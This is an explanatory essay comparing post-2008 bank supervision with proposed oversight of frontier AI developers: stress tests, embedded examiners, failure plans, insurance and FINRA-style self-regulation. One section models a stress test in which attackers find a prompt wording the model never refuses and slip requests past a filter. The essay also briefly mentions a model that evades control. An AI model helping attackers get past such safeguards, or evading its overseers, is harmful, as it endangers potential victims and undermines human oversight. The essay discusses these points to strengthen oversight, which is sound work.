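The bank passes because the minimum is 4.5%, and it could lose another $12.5 billion before reaching it. If the estimated loss were $40 billion, the ratio would fall to 4%, and the bank would have to raise capital or take less risk.

The best-known stress test was in the United States in 2009, when investors doubted that large banks could survive the financial crisis. Federal agencies tested the 19 largest banking groups to see how much capital they needed to keep lending if the recession became worse than expected, according to the Federal Reserve (2009). Headlines listed by beSpacific reported possible losses of up to $599 billion and a total capital shortfall of $75 billion at ten banks. By November those ten had added more than $77 billion of common equity, the strongest form of capital, and the Federal Reserve (2009) said the published results had helped increase public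 confidence.

The results were easier to believe because the Treasury had offered capital to banks that could not raise it from private investors. Without that offer, publishing a bank's shortfall might have scared its creditors into withdrawing their money.

Stress tests can also miss the risk that later causes a bank to fail. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed an EU test in July 2011 and needed a rescue three months later. SVB reported a capital ratio of about 12% at the end of 2022, the same as the bank in the example. It had grown so quickly that it had not yet faced its first full supervisory test. It might have passed, because the main scenarios at the time assumed that interest rates would fall in a recession, while SVB was hurt by rising rates.

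### A stress test for safeguards

To test for dangers such as a criminal using a developer's model to attack a hospital, an authority could specify an attack and measure how well the developer's safeguards resist it. The developer's capital would show only whether it could absorb financial losses.

Suppose a developer has three safeguards against people who want help with a cyber-attack. In the test scenario, attackers have found a wording that the model never refuses, and they can hide half of their requests from the filter. The figures in this example are invented.

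| Safeguard | Share of remaining attempts it stops normally | Share it stops in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | 90% | 0% |
| A filter blocks the answer | 90% | 50% |
| Staff notice and close the account in time | 80% | 80% |

The share of attempts that succeed is:

Normally: 10% × 10% × 20% = 0.2%

In the scenario: 100% × 50% × 20% = 10%

If the authority allowed no more than 1% to succeed, the developer would meet the standard on an ordinary day but fail the stress test.

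Even a maximum attack success rate of 1% could be too lenient, because attackers can try again. At that rate, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰). At a 10% success rate, the chance is 88%. Real attackers may do better, because they learn from their failures and can reuse a method that works. A standard based on effort would be more useful. For example, the authority could require the safeguards to withstand attacks by ten experts for 500 hours.

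The 19 banks faced the same assumptions about the economy, and developers should likewise face equally skilled attackers so that their results are comparable. But the exact attacks would have to stay secret, because a developer that knew the wording of an attack could block it. Bank tests don't have this problem to the same degree, since publishing a recession scenario does not make the recession much easier to survive.

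A failed test also needs a consequence. A bank can sell shares to fill a capital shortfall, but a developer may not know how to fix its safeguards quickly, so the authority would need the legal power to limit who could use the model until it passed a second test. It would also need the legal power to test models that only the developer's own staff used.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a wider system modelled on the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. It mainly addresses risks that build up together inside developers before release. One part would pass warnings from the people who find a danger to a coordinator, and then to people who can defend against it. Another would set safety buffers. The paper presents the system as a specification for governments and developers to criticise and try out. The buffers would be difficult to set because frontier AI has no record comparable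 to the many past recessions and bank failures that helped regulators choose capital requirements.

### Examiners and confidential ratings

Almost everything US bank supervisors tell banks about their condition comes from examinations. According to the Systemic Risk Centre, a team of up to a dozen people may take six to twelve weeks to complete one examination. Each of the largest banks also has examiners who work on it all year.

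US examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market prices, and give it an overall rating. The ratings are confidential, partly because a bad one could start a run on the bank. A poorly rated bank may still pay more for deposit insurance and find it harder to get approval for a merger. Examiners also send the bank formal findings about problems it has to fix.

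SVB failed even though it had such examiners. The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its supervision of the bank and concluded that directors and managers had failed to manage the bank's risks. It also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they found. SVB had 31 open findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than half a year preparing an enforcement agreement, but the bank failed before they issued it.

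Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB) failure, said supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action", according to Zahn (2023), in *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*. The review partly attributed "a less assertive supervisory approach" to a 2018 law and a change in policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Unflinching’ Fed panel report reveals causes of Silicon Valley Bank’s downfall*. SVB was one of three banks that failed that spring. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, noted that these were the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in US history, measured by assets in the dollars of the time.

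Several researchers have proposed similar supervision for AI developers. Jonas Schuett and colleagues suggested in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, favoured supervision as a way to manage the risks while allowing innovation. Bennett argued that broad access to information, continuous monitoring and detailed knowledge of one company matter more than working on site.

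The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would embed government evaluators in AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would have independent organisations do the testing. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors, said "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, and developers may have released several new generations of models by then.

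SVB's examiners knew about many of its problems, so access alone will not be enough. Examiners of AI developers would also need a rule that turned unfixed problems into restrictions, so that doing nothing was no longer the easiest course for a cautious supervisor. For example, they could rate each developer on the security of its models, its control over internal use, the quality of its testing and its management. If a serious finding about security stayed open for 60 days, the developer would have to stop training larger models until it fixed the problem. A senior official could grant an extension but would have to give reasons in writing.

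The cost would be small for these companies. Putting a permanent team of 12 at each of six developers would take 72 people. Thomas puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so the teams would cost about $72 million a year. That is less than half a day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Finding 72 people with the right skills who did not already work for a developer would be harder than paying them.

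Evaluators would need protection from politicians as well as from companies. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the US government's AI testing centre were reporting informally to the White House, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. If the White House wanted a favoured company to release a model quickly, it could pressure the model's testers.

### Three lines of defence inside the company

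Examiners depend heavily on a company's own checks, because a dozen people cannot review everything it does. Many banks organise these checks in three lines of defence. The people who make loans or trades manage the risks they take, a separate risk department sets and monitors limits, and internal auditors check whether the first two groups are doing their jobs.

Schuett applied this model to AI in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). At a developer, the research and product teams would be the first line, a risk or safety department the second, and internal audit the third. In a later paper on internal audit at frontier developers, Schuett argued that auditors should be independent of senior managers and report directly to the board. Auditors could tell directors if managers were ignoring the safety team, and employees could bring concerns to them. They could also check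 whether managers had acted on the findings of independent validators.

A firm's organisation chart can show three lines of defence even when some of them don't work. SVB had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, when interest rates were rising fast. A developer's board would therefore need to know who held each post, whether that person had enough staff, and when they had last stopped something.

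Six developers have promised part of this system. In September 2026 they signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that requires each of them to form an internal safety monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Reviews by the companies' boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). But there is no penalty for missing a deadline, and a company could meet the audit requirement by hiring an auditor with no power to delay a model.

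### Plans for a developer's failure

After the 2008 crisis, the United States began requiring its largest banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills. A plan identifies the operations essential to customers and markets, the subsidiaries and contracts that support them, and the steps for selling or closing the rest. In 2016, regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks.

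Authorities do not always follow the plans in a crisis. When SVB failed on a Friday, the government moved its deposits to a temporary "bridge bank" that opened on Monday, but it also had to promise to protect deposits above the insurance limit. A week later, Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over its rival Credit Suisse with state support, instead of using their plan for winding it up. The planning can still be worthwhile, because it identifies a bank's most important contracts before the bank fails.

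A developer would need to plan both for running out of money and for having to withdraw a dangerous model. Something like the second has already happened. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it, Thomas reported, although the government later lifted the restrictions. In June, regulators were asking banks whether they had exit strategies in case an AI vendor had a safety breach, according to The Daily Record (2026). Those strategies would work better if the vendor also had a plan.

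| Part of the plan | If the developer runs out of money | If it has to withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Keep the model running for essential customers while they switch | Move customers to an older model that does not have the same fault |
| Money | Hold a reserve for computing and staff | Hold a reserve for running the replacement |
| Model weights | A named custodian protects them until the authorities approve a buyer | The developer locks them away and gives only investigators access |
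| Staff | Pay security and operations staff to stay | Keep the researchers who can find the fault |

Keeping a failed developer's model running for essential users could cost much less than rescuing the whole company. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion a month on computing for its customers, and hospitals, banks and other essential users account for 10% of that spending. Serving them for four months would cost $800 million. The developer would have to know in advance who these customers were, including those who reached its models through a cloud company, and its suppliers would have to agree not to cut it off as soon as it filed for bankruptcy.

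The weights would need more protection than a bank's assets do. A bankruptcy court normally tries to get as much money as possible for creditors, so it might favour the highest bidder even if that bidder had poor security. The plan could name a custodian and require the authorities to approve the buyer. But if the custodian held a copy of the weights, thieves would have a second target. A safer plan might leave the encrypted weights where they were and divide the key among five institutions, so that any three could unlock them together.

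A developer could also face both emergencies at once, because withdrawing its best model would remove much of the revenue it needed to pay for long-term computing contracts. Its failure plan should therefore assume that it can no longer sell its most profitable product.

### Capital and insurance

Capital rules help prevent bank failures by making owners bear more of the losses. After the 2008 crisis, international standards raised the minimum ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets from 2% to 4.5%, and most banks have to hold more. The same ratio would make little sense for an AI developer, because the harm its models could do has almost nothing to do with the value of its assets. The rules for investment firms in the UK and EU are a better comparison. Many of these firms must hold capital worth at least a quarter of their annual fixed costs so that they can close in an orderly way.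 Under that rule, a developer with fixed costs of $20 billion a year would need $5 billion in capital. This could pay for its failure plan but would not compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

Insurance could give developers a reason to watch each other. Riskier banks pay more for deposit insurance, and the US deposit insurer can examine banks and close those that fail. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposed a mutual insurer for AI that would enforce standards, have developers review each other's incidents and pool safety research. Each member would lose money if another was careless, so it would want its competitors to meet the standards. But if five members contributed $2 billion each, the $10 billion fund would cover only 1% of a $1 trillion disaster. Insurers also struggle when many losses come at once. The US fund that insured deposits at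 savings and loan associations became insolvent in the 1980s after many of them failed.

### Self-regulation on the FINRA model

The most widely discussed proposal in the United States during 2026 borrowed from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for securities brokers. Brokers must follow FINRA's rules and fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the rules and can change them. According to Thomas, FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. Congress has used similar arrangements for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

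FINRA's experts can miss a crime even though they know the industry well. In 2009, a committee of FINRA's board found that its examiners had missed opportunities to uncover fraud by Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage was a FINRA member. The SEC had also missed the fraud despite repeated tips, so direct government supervision would not necessarily have caught it.

Thomas proposed a private rule-making body for AI, with a majority of independent board members, examiners who audit developers throughout the life of a model, and a charge on computing providers to fund it. Developers would name safety officers who could lose their professional licences for approving bad tests. A government supervisor would approve the body's rules and write its own if the body failed to act. The main advantage of a private body is that it can pay engineers far more than a government department can, and write rules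 faster.

By July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, supported the general idea, and the administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The three companies then planned their own body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

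That body would lack much of what gives FINRA its authority. Brokers must belong to FINRA to deal with the public, whereas a developer could presumably leave a voluntary group whose rules it disliked. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (Steele, 2026) argued that self-regulatory bodies could have a narrow role in overseeing AI but could not replace public oversight. The planned group could still usefully agree on how to report incidents and what qualifications auditors need, since a future regulator could adopt both.

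A body with legal force would face the opposite objection, that a private organisation should not hold so much power. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas has written a paper on whether such a body could survive constitutional scrutiny (Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). Thomas notes that a private body's rules cannot lawfully take effect without government approval, so the supervisor would have to approve each one. That approval would probably help in court, but it would also give politicians more influence over a body meant to be independent of them.

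### Objections to the comparison with banking

A basic difficulty is that there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Banks and their supervisors can express most losses in dollars, but stolen weights, help with a bioweapon and a model that evades control have no common unit. Bank regulators also started with crude measures. The first international capital rules, in 1988, put assets into a handful of risk categories, so a loan to a sound company counted the same as a loan to a weak one. AI regulators could likewise begin with narrow tests of one danger at a time and improve them. They should not combine the results into a single score, because a developer might then offset a serious weakness in one area with good results in others.

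There are also very few frontier developers. More than 500 US banks failed between 2008 and 2014, which gave supervisors many failures to learn from. An AI regulator supervising six companies could not work out statistically which warning signs matter, and each company would be large enough to argue with it on equal terms. But the regulator could afford to supervise so few companies closely, and it could learn from near misses and from tests designed to make safeguards fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Bennett compares with supervision of AI companies, keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants even though serious accidents are extremely rare.

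A more serious objection is that some harms from AI are irreversible. Bank supervisors accept that some banks will fail, because an insurer can repay depositors and another bank can take over the branches. Nobody can bring back people killed in an attack or recall stolen model weights after they are published. Examiners would have to act on these dangers before training or deployment, rather than let a developer continue as usual while it fixed problems, and accept that they would sometimes delay a safe model. Banking methods fit outages and bankruptcies much better, because customers can recover from both.

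Companies can also learn to satisfy a supervisor without becoming safer. When SVB's models showed that it was taking too much risk, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of reducing the risk. Similarly, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that each of the three leading AI developers had walked back or worked around its safety commitments within two years. Examiners can make this harder by spending less time on policies and more on results. They could pick a restriction the developer says it enforces, try to break it, and ask to see every change to the danger thresholds since the last visit.

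Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a risk in both finance and AI. SVB's chief executive sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB, until the day the bank failed. Such directors do not take part in supervision, but the arrangement did little to encourage public trust. AI developers have the money and expertise to help write their own rules. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticised a leaked bill, which Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, for being much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Rotating examiners between companies would reduce the risk of capture, although each new team would need months to understand its company. Publishing the number of overdue findings at each developer would also help, because outsiders would notice if the regulator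 stopped enforcing them.

Finally, supervision could slow innovation. If a developer released a model every 12 weeks and a six-week review could start only when the model was finished, each release would come six weeks late. Embedded examiners could do most of the review during training, leaving perhaps a week of final tests. *From Principles to Rules* would also limit close oversight to companies that develop frontier systems, leaving most AI businesses with lighter rules.

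Strict rules can also push activity elsewhere. After 2008, tighter bank regulation helped move some business lending to private funds that supervisors knew less about. AI development could likewise move to countries or companies outside the rules. To limit this, Thomas would bar cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model in the United States unless it met the same standards as American ones. This would cover most business users, but it would not stop a determined individual from downloading an open-weight model from abroad.
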